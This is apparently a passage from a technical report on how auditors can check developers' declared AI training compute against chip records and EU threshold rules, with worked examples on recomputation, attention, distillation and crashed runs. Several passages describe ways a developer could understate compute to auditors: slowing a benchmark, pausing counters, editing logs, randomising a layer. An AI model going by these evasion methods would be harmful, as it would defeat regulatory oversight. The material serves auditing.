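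To test the method, Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 matrix multiplications whose exact operation counts they knew. The formula slightly overstated utilisation because chips pad matrices to convenient sizes. After a correction for this padding, its estimate was within two percentage points of the true value in at least 95 per cent of tests for every chip and number format.

Agreement was looser on the 608 real jobs, where the counters and the software's MFU differed by 6 percentage points on average. Some of that difference came from faulty software counts, like the one for the job on 288 chips. Correcting that job's count lowered its MFU to 18 per cent, well below the counters' 26 per cent. The two measurements agreed better on large jobs, with an average difference of between 2 and 12 per cent of the MFU for every group of jobs on at least 768 chips. This is encouraging for audits of big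 training runs, although the evidence comes from Nvidia engineers studying Nvidia chips in one cluster.

The counters also measure everything the tensor cores do, so they give something close to HFU. Operators control the records and can pause the program that collects these counters, sometimes for a good reason, because tools for tuning software need the same hardware. According to Nvidia, the records then contain blank values for every chip that the program monitors. An auditor could see the gap but could not tell from these records what the chips ran during it.

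The auditor could also benchmark the cluster by having the developer repeat a short stretch of the declared training on it and measuring the tokens processed per second. Multiplying this speed by the active hours gives the number of tokens the cluster could have processed, which tests D without relying on the developer's token count. The auditor would still have to inspect the model to check P. A developer could slow the benchmark, for instance by switching on a debugging option like the one in the robotics case, so that the auditor infers less compute. Running a simple matrix test alongside the benchmark would reveal slow chips but not slow training software.

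Where neither counters nor benchmarks are available, an auditor can estimate utilisation from similar systems. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the highest estimate of operations is three times the lowest, so this method detects only large errors. It is more useful when the comparison is limited to systems with the same type of chip, a similar model and a cluster of similar size. An unusually low implied utilisation could indicate undeclared work, but slow communication between chips can produce the same result, so an auditor looking for understatement should treat it as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof.

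### Errors in the peak rate

A measured U is useful only with the right peak rate. Nvidia's peak figure for the H100, 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, is the product of 132 processing blocks, 4,096 16-bit operations per block per cycle, and 1,830 million cycles per second. Most other parts of the chip can run at up to 1,980 million cycles per second, and using that clock speed instead would make the calculated peak 8 per cent too high.

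Copying the sparse rate from a data sheet causes a larger error. Nvidia's sparse format lets the chip skip half of the parameters, so the stated rate is twice the dense rate, and any compute estimate based on it is doubled too.

Doubling the H100's 16-bit peak rate is correct for work in FP8, an 8-bit format. The chip's peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 1,978 × 10^12 FLOP/s in FP8, and the European guidelines count 8-bit operations in full. The higher figure alone does not show whether doubling was correct, because it is also the chip's sparse 16-bit rate. Epoch AI warns that an estimate could be off by a factor of four if the developer has not reported the number format or whether it used tensor cores.

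Many training runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total operations by the time they would take if each format ran at its own peak. If H100s perform half of the operations in FP8 and half in BF16, the effective peak is 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The simple average of the two peaks, 1,484 × 10^12 FLOP/s, is too high because the chip spends more time on the slower format.

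When an auditor cannot separate the number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest one. This is cautious when deciding which developers to examine, but in a comparison with declared compute it could double the metered figure and create a discrepancy that the developer did not cause.

A higher peak also does not guarantee faster training. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 newer Nvidia chips that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When the engineers switched to 16-bit numbers alone to investigate problems, the speed in FLOP/s hardly changed. Utilisation, which is speed divided by peak, rose only because the 16-bit peak was lower. An auditor who applies a typical 16-bit utilisation to an FP8 peak could therefore overestimate the compute considerably.

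The two counters do not record which number format a chip is using, so they give U but not H. The Kempner Institute lists separate counters for 16-bit and 8-bit work on the tensor cores of recent Nvidia chips, which could show which format was used. It would also help if developers reported the FLOP/s achieved per chip as well as the percentage of peak. A speed of 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s is 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak and 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. If the developer reports 20 per cent and the auditor applies it to the 16-bit peak, the estimate will be half the true figure.

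### Ten thousand chips for sixty days

Suppose that a cloud company's records show that a developer reserved 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At the 16-bit peak, the ceiling is

10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the chips average about 19.5 per cent of that peak on work that counts towards the threshold. If all the work is in FP8, the peak doubles and the chips need to average only about 9.8 per cent of it.

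| Average utilisation | Compute with 16-bit numbers (FLOP) | Compute with 8-bit numbers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |

A declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format implies a utilisation of 17.6 per cent. That is below the ranges that Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues consider typical, and a company paying for 14.4 million chip-hours has a strong reason to achieve higher utilisation. But some of Nvidia's own large jobs had even lower utilisation, so the auditor cannot reject the declaration on this basis.

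Now suppose that counters covering the whole period show 24 per cent. The chips then performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which seems to put the model over the threshold. But if the developer recomputed every forward pass, about a quarter of those operations were repeats. Subtracting them leaves 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, within 3 per cent of the declaration.

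## Operations that chips perform and declarations leave out

In the last example, recomputation accounted for almost all of the difference between the counters and the declaration. Other ordinary parts of developing a model also separate the two figures, in either direction. For example, evaluations on the training cluster raise the metered figure, while generating training data elsewhere can raise the declared one.

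### Recomputation

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and these can take up more memory than a chip has. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for their size. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions and a single text of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 275 gigabytes, whereas the Nvidia chips in the paper's experiments had 80 gigabytes each. Splitting the model across many chips helps, but often not enough. With full recomputation, the chips store only the input to each layer, about 5 gigabytes in this case, and recalculate the rest during the backward pass.

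Repeating the forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token:

2PD + 2PD + 4PD = 8PD

With full recomputation, the chips perform 8PD operations, a third more than 6PD. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 9 × 10^24. Training time can increase by slightly more than a third. When Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation raised the time from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, or 39 per cent. The increase exceeded a third because the ordinary backward pass did some of its arithmetic while the chips were exchanging data.

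"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" also proposes recomputing only the parts of attention that fill a lot of memory but need few operations. In its calculations, this adds 2.7 per cent to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6 per cent for a model with 530 billion parameters. Developers can also recompute some layers and store the activations of others. A developer's statement that it "used recomputation" could therefore explain a difference of 2 per cent or of 33 per cent, so an auditor needs to know which setting the developer used.

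Recomputation can explain only a limited excess over the declared figure. If a developer declared 10^25 FLOP and its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, repeating the forward pass once would raise the expected total to only 1.33 × 10^25. The other 1.7 × 10^24 would need another explanation, such as software that repeats some layers more than once.

An auditor could measure how much work the chips repeat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of a declared program while a software profiler or the chip's own counters record the operations. The auditor could then compare the count for one training step with 6P times the tokens in that step. The report also considers a stricter system in which the inspector assumes that almost every operation is useful to the model, so that nobody can hide training by claiming it was recomputation. Honest developers that do recompute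 would then have operations they couldn't account for. The report suggests capping the ratio of HFU to MFU, but notes that the strictest cap, effectively a ban on recomputation, would make training much less efficient.

Counting recomputation can also determine whether a developer crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission neither requires developers to count it nor defines utilisation in a way that excludes it. If the developer in the example used full recomputation, its HFU was 42 per cent and its MFU was 32 per cent. Using HFU gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while using MFU gives 9 × 10^24, so permitted methods can put the developer on either side of the threshold. Requiring MFU alone would remove the ambiguity but would not give an auditor an independent check. Reporting both figures would be better, because an auditor can measure HFU and then examine why the two differ.

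### Attention over long inputs

The 6PD formula omits the operations attention uses to compare tokens. In each layer, the model holds a list of d numbers for every token, where d is the model's width. It multiplies each token's list with those of the earlier tokens, once to measure their relevance and once to combine their contents. Each step takes about 2d operations per earlier token, and a token in a text of n tokens has n/2 earlier tokens on average. The forward pass therefore needs 2dn extra operations per token in each layer, and the forward and backward passes together need 6dn.

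A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, for which the 6PD formula already counts 72d² operations per token. The share that the formula misses is

6dn ÷ 72d² = n ÷ 12d

Suppose the hypothetical model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which gives it about 100 billion parameters. With texts of 8,000 tokens, attention adds 6.5 per cent to 6PD, more than the 5 per cent that the Frontier Model Forum would allow for all approximations together. With texts of 128,000 tokens, attention doubles the total. Some software also calculates the products with later tokens and then discards them, so the chips perform twice the necessary attention work.

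The Commission's guidelines accept 6PD for a dense model whose parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input. This condition probably comes from the calculation above, which compares one twelfth of the tokens with the model's width. The Commission seems to have written "parameters" where "width" belongs. At 128,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,700, which is more than the example model's width. The corrected condition would therefore rule out 6PD for that model, although the published one accepts it.

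Formulas for the compute used to generate text have the same gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates the work needed to recheck a sample of a model's outputs, and states that its formula omits these attention products. Its highest estimate assumes texts of 100,000 tokens. At that length, attention would add about 80 per cent in a model as wide as the one above.

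Attention contributes directly to parameter updates, so European developers should count its operations. If they use the 6PD estimate when training on long texts, they will declare too little compute, and an operation counter will correctly show more.

### Mixture-of-experts models and frozen parameters

The developer of a mixture-of-experts model can also overstate its compute by mistakenly putting the total number of parameters into 6PD instead of the active number. If the hypothetical model had a trillion parameters and used 100 billion of them per token, this mistake would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Records of chip-hours alone would expose the error, since the eight million chip-hours in the example could supply at most 2.85 × 10^25 FLOP. The mistake would be harder to spot if the total were only twice the active number, because the declaration would then be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and imply a utilisation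 of 63 per cent, which is suspiciously high but possible.

Frozen parameters need a different correction. Suppose a developer adds image handling to a language model by freezing its 100 billion parameters and training a new 10-billion-parameter component with them on a trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues count six operations per token for each trained parameter and four for each frozen one, which gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting six for all 110 billion parameters would give 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and ignoring the frozen ones would give 6 × 10^22.

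The operation count also depends on the order of the layers. The figure of four operations per parameter assumes that the error signal has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the trained ones. If all the frozen layers come first, the software can stop the backward pass before reaching them. They then need only the two operations per parameter of the forward pass, and the total falls to 2.6 × 10^23. An auditor can't tell which total applies without a description of how the model's parts fit together.

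### Evaluations and shared chips

Developers test a model at intervals during training, often on the same cluster. European developers may leave these tests out of the declared figure, but the chip records will include them. The tests usually take little compute because they need only forward passes. If the developer in the example tested 500 saved copies of the model on 100 million tokens each, the tests would take 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.1 per cent of the declared compute. A developer that attributes a 10 per cent difference between the records and the declaration to testing should therefore be able to show logs of several trillion test tokens.

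Chips may also run work unrelated to the declared model. For example, a training job using 16-bit numbers can share a chip with a customer chatbot using 8-bit numbers, and the usual logs cannot separate the two. Erben and colleagues expect this to be rare in the largest training runs, because it is difficult to fit both programs into a chip's memory. Developers could avoid the problem by running the work that counts toward the declared total on its own chips, though sending data between those chips and the others may slow the job down.

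A developer could also misreport how it uses a whole data centre. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that owns its data centre and claims to use 80 per cent of it to serve customers and 20 per cent for training, when all of it is working on one training run. An honest developer with the same chip-hours would need to prove that the 80 per cent really was serving customers. Network records could help, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, while chips that serve separate customers do not.

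### Reinforcement learning

The forward passes in evaluations leave the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates text, but the software then trains it on the results. A round of training for a language model typically has four steps:

1. The model generates several answers to each problem in a set. This takes about two operations per parameter for every token.
2. A program or a reward model scores the answers. Checking the result of a sum costs almost nothing, but a reward model has to make forward passes of its own.
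3. In some methods, an earlier copy of the model also processes the answers, so that the software can keep the new version from drifting too far from it. This takes another two operations per parameter per token.
4. The software trains the model on some or all of the answers, at six operations per parameter per token.

The 6PD formula covers only the last step, and only if D includes the tokens from this stage. How much it misses depends on f, the share of generated tokens that the developer trains on. Leaving aside the second and third steps, generation takes up

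2 ÷ (2 + 6f)

of the operations. If the developer trains on every answer, the share is 25 per cent. If it trains on one in ten, the share is 77 per cent.

Generating training data can use most of the compute even when the developer discards none of the data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

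Other methods use very little compute. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For Tülu 405B, a large open model, Erben and colleagues calculate that training on 150 million tokens and running an earlier copy of the model on them took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, but it excludes the compute used to generate the answers.

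Few published figures show the share of compute used after pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and themselves estimate about 1 per cent for one stage of fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3. They add that only DeepSeek, among developers of such reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its methods. Two estimates from 2025 for models of that generation are a weak basis for judging a developer's claims in 2026. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of tokens generated and the number used for training.

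Chip-hours overstate how much compute generation uses. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory again at each step, so they often spend more time waiting than they do in training. Suppose the hypothetical model generates a trillion tokens of answers and trains on all of them. Generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^23. If the chips achieve 10 per cent utilisation in generation and 35 per cent in training, generation takes 54 per cent of the chip-hours but performs only a quarter of the operations. An auditor who applied 35 per cent to all the hours would overestimate the total compute by about 60 per cent.

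An operation counter would avoid this error, and it would also be easier to interpret during generation than during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that HFU and MFU are normally equal when a model is only generating text, because there is no backward pass for which the chips might repeat earlier work.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Using synthetic data can require compute at three stages: training the model that generates the data, running that model, and training the new model on the data. The 6PD formula counts only the third stage, while the European cumulative amount also includes the second if the data are private.

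The compute needed to generate each token of training text rises quickly as developers keep a smaller share of what they generate. If the model that generates the text and the new model are the same size and the developer keeps one token in ten, generating each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. In the earlier example, generating 10 trillion tokens of private text took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while training on the 1 trillion that the developer kept took 6 × 10^23.

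Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that such data resemble human-written text, because a developer can store them and use them for many models, and that a company should not have a higher total because it generates data instead of buying them. They would still count compute for data that are useful only for the current state of one model, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Their distinction is reasonable in principle, but the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the preamble for private data.

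Distillation can take even more computation. In one version, a teacher model processes every training token and passes on the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which gives the smaller student model more information than the correct answer alone would. The teacher performs two operations per parameter per token and the student performs six, so the teacher does more computation than the student when it has more than three times as many parameters.

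Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters processes all the same tokens, its forward passes take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not discuss this version of distillation specifically. If the teacher's outputs count as private synthetic data, which seems the natural reading, the teacher's forward passes put the student over the threshold, even though 6PD doesn't include them.

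### Work outside the metered cluster

Generation often happens outside the main training cluster. The chips in a training run have to stay closely connected, but Erben and colleagues note that operators can run finished models across smaller sites. A correct declaration can then include more compute than meters on the training cluster record.

The compute used to generate training data is even harder to count when the developer buys the data from another company's model. The developer knows from its invoices how many tokens it bought, but may not know the model's size or which chips it ran on. Even complete chip records from the training cluster would not help an auditor fill those gaps. If the developer bought a trillion tokens from a model with between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, producing them took roughly 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which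 answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute.

Reusing the parameters of older models raises the same problem. Erben and colleagues ask what total to assign if a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest the largest single figure, 10^25 FLOP, as a practical default, but admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission would add up the training compute of all ten models, which gives 10^26 FLOP before any further training. Chip records from the final run would not show either total.

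FlexHEG, a proposed design that puts a second processor beside each AI chip, could in principle track work from one cluster to another. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each processor attaches a signed "receipt" to the data it passes on, stating how much computation went into producing that data. Tracing the receipts back to the model's random starting values would give the total for the finished model. The system has to track where the operations came from, because simply adding up the receipts would count some operations more than once. If a dataset that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate went to 1,000 chips and each added the full amount to its own total, the sum would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

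*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a log that lists each source separately. It estimates that a log with a million sources would need about 30 megabytes, so storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the log would include all operations that could have contributed to a result, including recomputation, so someone would still have to subtract whatever the rule excludes. It would also have gaps wherever data came from chips without the extra processor.

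Until such a system exists, differences in opposite directions can offset each other. Suppose the hypothetical developer generated its 10 trillion tokens of private text elsewhere and then used full recomputation in the training run. It correctly declares a cumulative 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and counters on the training cluster show 1.2 × 10^25. The totals differ by only 9 per cent because the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of recomputation that the declaration omits is partly offset by the 2 × 10^24 FLOP of data generation that the counters missed. An auditor who compared only the totals might accept them without discovering either item, and could miss a false declaration of similar size in the same way.

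The table assumes a meter that counts operations on the training cluster. The last column refers to the cumulative amount under the European guidelines, which is the amount compared with the 10^25 threshold.

| Item | Recorded by the meter? | Included in 6PD? | Counted under EU rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward and backward passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation | Yes | No | Developer may leave it out |
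| Comparing tokens in attention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experts that a token does not use | No | Only if P wrongly includes them | No |
| Passes through frozen parameters | Yes | Yes, but at too high a rate | Yes |
| Evaluations | If run on the cluster | No | Developer may leave them out |
| Unrelated jobs on the same chips | Yes | No | No |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | If run on the cluster | No | Yes, under the general rule |
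| Training a reward model | If run on the cluster | No | Developer may leave it out |
| Generating private synthetic data | If run on the cluster | No | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | If run on the cluster | No | Developer may leave it out |
| Training a teacher model | Usually not | No | Developer may leave it out |
| Running a teacher model to produce private training data | If run on the cluster | No | Yes |
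| Private data from another company's model | No | No | Yes |
| Training older models whose parameters the developer reuses | Usually not | No | Yes |

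## Failed, restarted and abandoned runs

Chips can also spend weeks on ordinary forward and backward passes that contribute nothing to the finished model. Meters record this work like any other training, but a developer that applies the 6PD formula only to the tokens behind the final model leaves it out. There are four common cases:

- A crash stops the run, and the developer loses all training since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.
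- Training goes wrong, and engineers deliberately return to an earlier checkpoint.
- The developer trains several branches from one checkpoint and abandons some of them.
- The developer runs separate experiments, often on smaller models, before or alongside the main run.

The European guidelines, the study by Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum's brief are all relevant to abandoned branches or experiments, but none has a rule for crashes or deliberate returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from their general principles.

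| Case | Chip records | 6PD on final tokens | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Lost training and idle time | Leaves it out | Probably leave out | Probably leave out | Probably leave out |
| Deliberate return | Discarded training | Leaves it out | Probably leave out | Probably leave out | Probably leave out |
| Abandoned branch | All of it, if on metered chips | Leaves it out | Count if it contributed to the model | Leave out | Leave out |
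| Separate experiments | All of them, if on metered chips | Leaves them out | May leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out | Probably leave out |

The Commission's general rule covers compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, so it excludes training that a crash wiped out. However, a developer using the hardware-based method will include the lost training unless it subtracts it. If the final model took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and crashes wiped out another 5 per cent, including the lost training would raise the total to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold.

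### What crashes cost

In a large training run the chips work in step, so one faulty chip can stop them all. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of that run. In that time the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for example to update firmware. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

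The standard estimate of the share of time lost is

lost share = d/T + T/(2M)

where d is the time needed to save a checkpoint, T is the interval between saves and M is the mean time between failures. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the training that crashes destroy: a failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it costs T/2, and this happens once in every M. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when T = √(2dM).

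Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B. A checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers per parameter, or 4,860 gigabytes, and Meta's storage could write two terabytes per second, so d is about 2.4 seconds. With a failure every 3.1 hours, the best interval between saves is just under four minutes. Saving and lost training then each take about 1 per cent of the time, or 2.1 per cent in total. If Meta had saved only every half hour, the total would have been about 8 per cent.

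Erben and colleagues cite Epoch AI's analysis when they write that failures during Llama 3 training reduced MFU by only an estimated 1 per cent. Epoch AI calculated that MFU fell from 41 to about 40 per cent, which is a drop of one percentage point but a loss of 2.1 per cent of the useful work. Epoch AI modelled this loss rather than measuring it, and assumed that Meta saved checkpoints at the best possible interval.

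The formula also omits the time needed to restart. If each restart takes r, the lost share rises by r/M. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Meta took about five minutes to reload a checkpoint. Over 419 interruptions, that adds 2.7 percentage points to the lost share, more than doubling it. Meta reported only that effective training time was above 90 per cent. An auditor should therefore treat a 2 per cent loss as the best case for this run and 10 per cent as the upper limit implied by Meta's figure.

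An auditor who measures reserved chip-hours sees all of the loss. An operation counter records the training lost in crashes, but very little while chips are saving or restarting. With the best interval between saves, Meta's chips would have performed only about 1 per cent more operations than the final model needed, even if failures took several per cent of their time.

Logs of active hours can be misleading because monitoring tools can count a stuck program as active. Meta found that a failed connection between chips often left a program stuck without an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that standard training software takes about ten minutes to detect most network failures, while the company's own inspections take 30 to 60 seconds. Ten minutes on 10,000 chips is nearly 1,700 chip-hours, all of which could appear in the logs as active.

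If U is averaged over all reserved hours, an auditor should not also deduct idle hours, because that would subtract the same time twice.

### Newer figures on reliability

Later studies report smaller losses on clusters of a similar size, but they don't all define losses the same way. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training performance, counts initial start-up, repairs after each failure and checkpoint saving as lost time. A presentation by Meta's Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*, subtracts restart overhead and lost progress but doesn't list checkpoint saving. For the same run, a developer could report a higher percentage of productive time under Meta's definition than under MoFa's.

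*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance achieved 97 per cent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips, and gives 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures for the same period. These figures can't all describe one run. If they did, a failure would have occurred about every three minutes, and the 3 per cent of lost time would have allowed only about five seconds for each, less than ByteDance's system needs just to detect most faults. The failure counts probably cover many other jobs, so an auditor shouldn't use them to calculate M.

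Failure rates are easier to compare per chip-hour than per hour. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) makes a similar argument for scientific supercomputers using server-hours, since 1,000 servers running for one hour face the same risk of failure as 500 running for two. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, a failure every 7.9 hours in a job on 1,024 chips, or one per 8,100 chip-hours. Because these rates differ sixfold within one company, an auditor needs the failure record of the cluster in question.

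Some runs have lost far more time to failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes one in which they took up 56 per cent of the total training time. A developer that claims a loss of this size could be telling the truth, but its logs should contain enough failures and long repairs to account for it.

Published training times may leave these losses out. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, gives "effective" training times of 36 days for its 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for its 7-billion-parameter model. It notes that hardware failures made the real times slightly longer but gives no figure. The team had to submit a new job by hand after each interruption, so one training run can appear in a cluster's records as many separate jobs.

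### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A crash normally destroys only the training done since the last checkpoint, but deliberately returning to an earlier checkpoint can discard days of training. Engineers may do this after a loss spike, a sudden rise in the model's prediction error, and then change the settings or skip some of the data. Meta reported few loss spikes for Llama 3.1 405B and no interventions to correct training that had gone wrong, so the compute discarded this way should be close to zero when that run's declared total is reconciled with chip records.

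Job logs can show how much training a developer discarded. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) uses logs from two clusters to get each job's start and end times and its first and last training steps. If a job starts at a lower step than the previous job reached, the training between those two steps did not contribute to the final model.

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical example, whose model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, processes 15 million tokens per step. Each step takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP, and a million steps produce the final model.

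| Job | First step | Last step | Steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| B | 399,800 | 700,000 | 300,200 |
| C | 650,000 | 1,000,000 | 350,000 |

The chips ran 1,050,200 steps. The 200-step overlap between A and B looks like the result of a crash and used a negligible 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The 50,000-step overlap between B and C used 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 per cent of the declared compute. That overlap is too long for an ordinary crash, so the auditor should ask for the engineers' notes on why they went back to an earlier step.

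A long overlap can still have an innocent technical cause. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* explains that ByteDance's system detects some faults only when the loss or the size of the updates jumps fivefold, after they have already damaged the training. The latest checkpoints may be damaged too, in which case engineers have to restart from an earlier checkpoint than the formula for lost time assumes.

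A developer can include the same discarded steps in its declaration by accident. If it takes D from a counter of all tokens that the chips processed, it gets 15.75 trillion and declares 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it counts only tokens from the steps that led to the final model, it gets 15 trillion and declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor needs to know which count the developer used before using discarded steps to explain a gap between the declaration and the chip records.

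In reinforcement learning, a restart can also destroy answers that the model has generated but not yet learned from. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents a system that preserves these answers and restarts training 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as ByteDance's system. Without such a system, operation counters will include the computation used to generate the lost answers. The European guidelines count discarded samples that the developer needed to choose the best ones. Answers lost in a crash weren't used for that choice, so the developer can probably leave them out of its declared total.

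### Abandoned branches

It may not be clear whether a branch was abandoned until the model is finished. When Meta refined Llama 3 after pre-training, it averaged the parameters of models from experiments with different data or settings. Runs that look like experiments in the chip records can therefore contribute to the final model. The Commission counts the training compute of all models whose parameters a developer averages. Erben and colleagues would count the models' shared training once and add the training unique to each.

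Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and trains four branches from it, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP on each. If it releases one branch and deletes the others, its total is 9.3 × 10^24. If it averages all four, its total is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The chips performed the same computation in both cases, apart from the negligible amount needed for averaging.

One could also argue for counting branches that a developer deletes. A developer that trains four branches to find the best one needs all four, just as it needs the discarded synthetic data that the Commission counts. The Commission has not extended its reasoning to branches, and leaving them out is the more natural reading for now, but a developer that does so should say so.

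### Experiments and the share of the final run

Separate experiments can be the largest source of difference between chip records and declared compute if the records cover a whole company. Erben and colleagues write that experimental branches use significant compute, but they give no figure. In a 2025 analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI concluded that most of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year, so an auditor can't apply its ratio to another developer. But it suggests that a large gap between company-wide records and a declaration is normal.

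Meta's chip holdings show a similar gap. Erben and colleagues note that the company announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s, and it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384, less than 5 per cent of that number. Some of the rest were unavailable for research because Meta also needs chips to run its products.

If the final run in the hypothetical example took a quarter of the developer's research compute, the developer would declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP while company-wide meters would record 3.6 × 10^25. The developer would have to attribute the other 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to experiments. If it lacked good records for a tenth of that, 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be unexplained, which is 30 per cent of the declared compute and more than enough to put the model over the threshold. An auditor would do better to work backwards from the jobs that produced the final model than to subtract experiments from the company's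 total.

### When a developer reuses a failed run

The hardest case is a long run that the developer declares a failure but keeps part of. Suppose the hypothetical developer first trained a model of the same design on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and stopped because the results were poor. It then did the declared training on 15 trillion tokens. The chips performed about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but how much of that counts under the European guidelines depends on what the developer kept.

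| What the developer reused | Cumulative training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Only the lessons its engineers learned | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| The same human-written training data | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| A trillion tokens of private text that the failed model generated | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| A checkpoint saved after 4 trillion tokens | 1.14 × 10^25 |
| The failed model's final parameters | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The last two rows follow from the Commission's rule that a developer must count the training behind any parameters it starts from. The exclusions that Erben and colleagues and the Forum propose cover discarded work, so they would not apply to these parameters, which the developer kept.

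The figure for generated text is less certain. It includes the forward passes that produced the text but not the training of the failed model. This assumes that the failed model counts as a "parent" in distillation, whose training compute the developer may leave out. If the Commission decided that this exemption did not apply, its general rule could require the developer to count the full 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the exemption does apply, developers have an incentive to transfer what a failed model learned by training a new model on its text rather than by reusing its parameters.

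Three kinds of record would show what the developer reused:

- Checkpoint lineage lists the checkpoint that each job loaded, going back to the model's random starting values. It would reveal parameters from the failed run.
- Data order lists the training data in the sequence in which the model processed them. Together with the origin of each file, it would reveal text from the failed model. It also gives the number of tokens on the path to the final model.
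- Job logs give the chips, times and training steps of each job, which an auditor can compare with the metered chip-hours.

Job logs alone can't show that a run started from scratch, because a new job can start at step 0 with parameters from an old run. A simple test is to check the loss at the first step. A model with random parameters gives every possible next token roughly the same probability, so with 100,000 possible tokens its loss starts near ln(100,000), or about 11.5. A model that has learned from trillions of tokens would normally start far lower. The test would catch careless reuse, but a developer could defeat it by editing the log or by randomising only the last layer. Randomising that layer would raise the initial loss while keeping most of what the model had learned.

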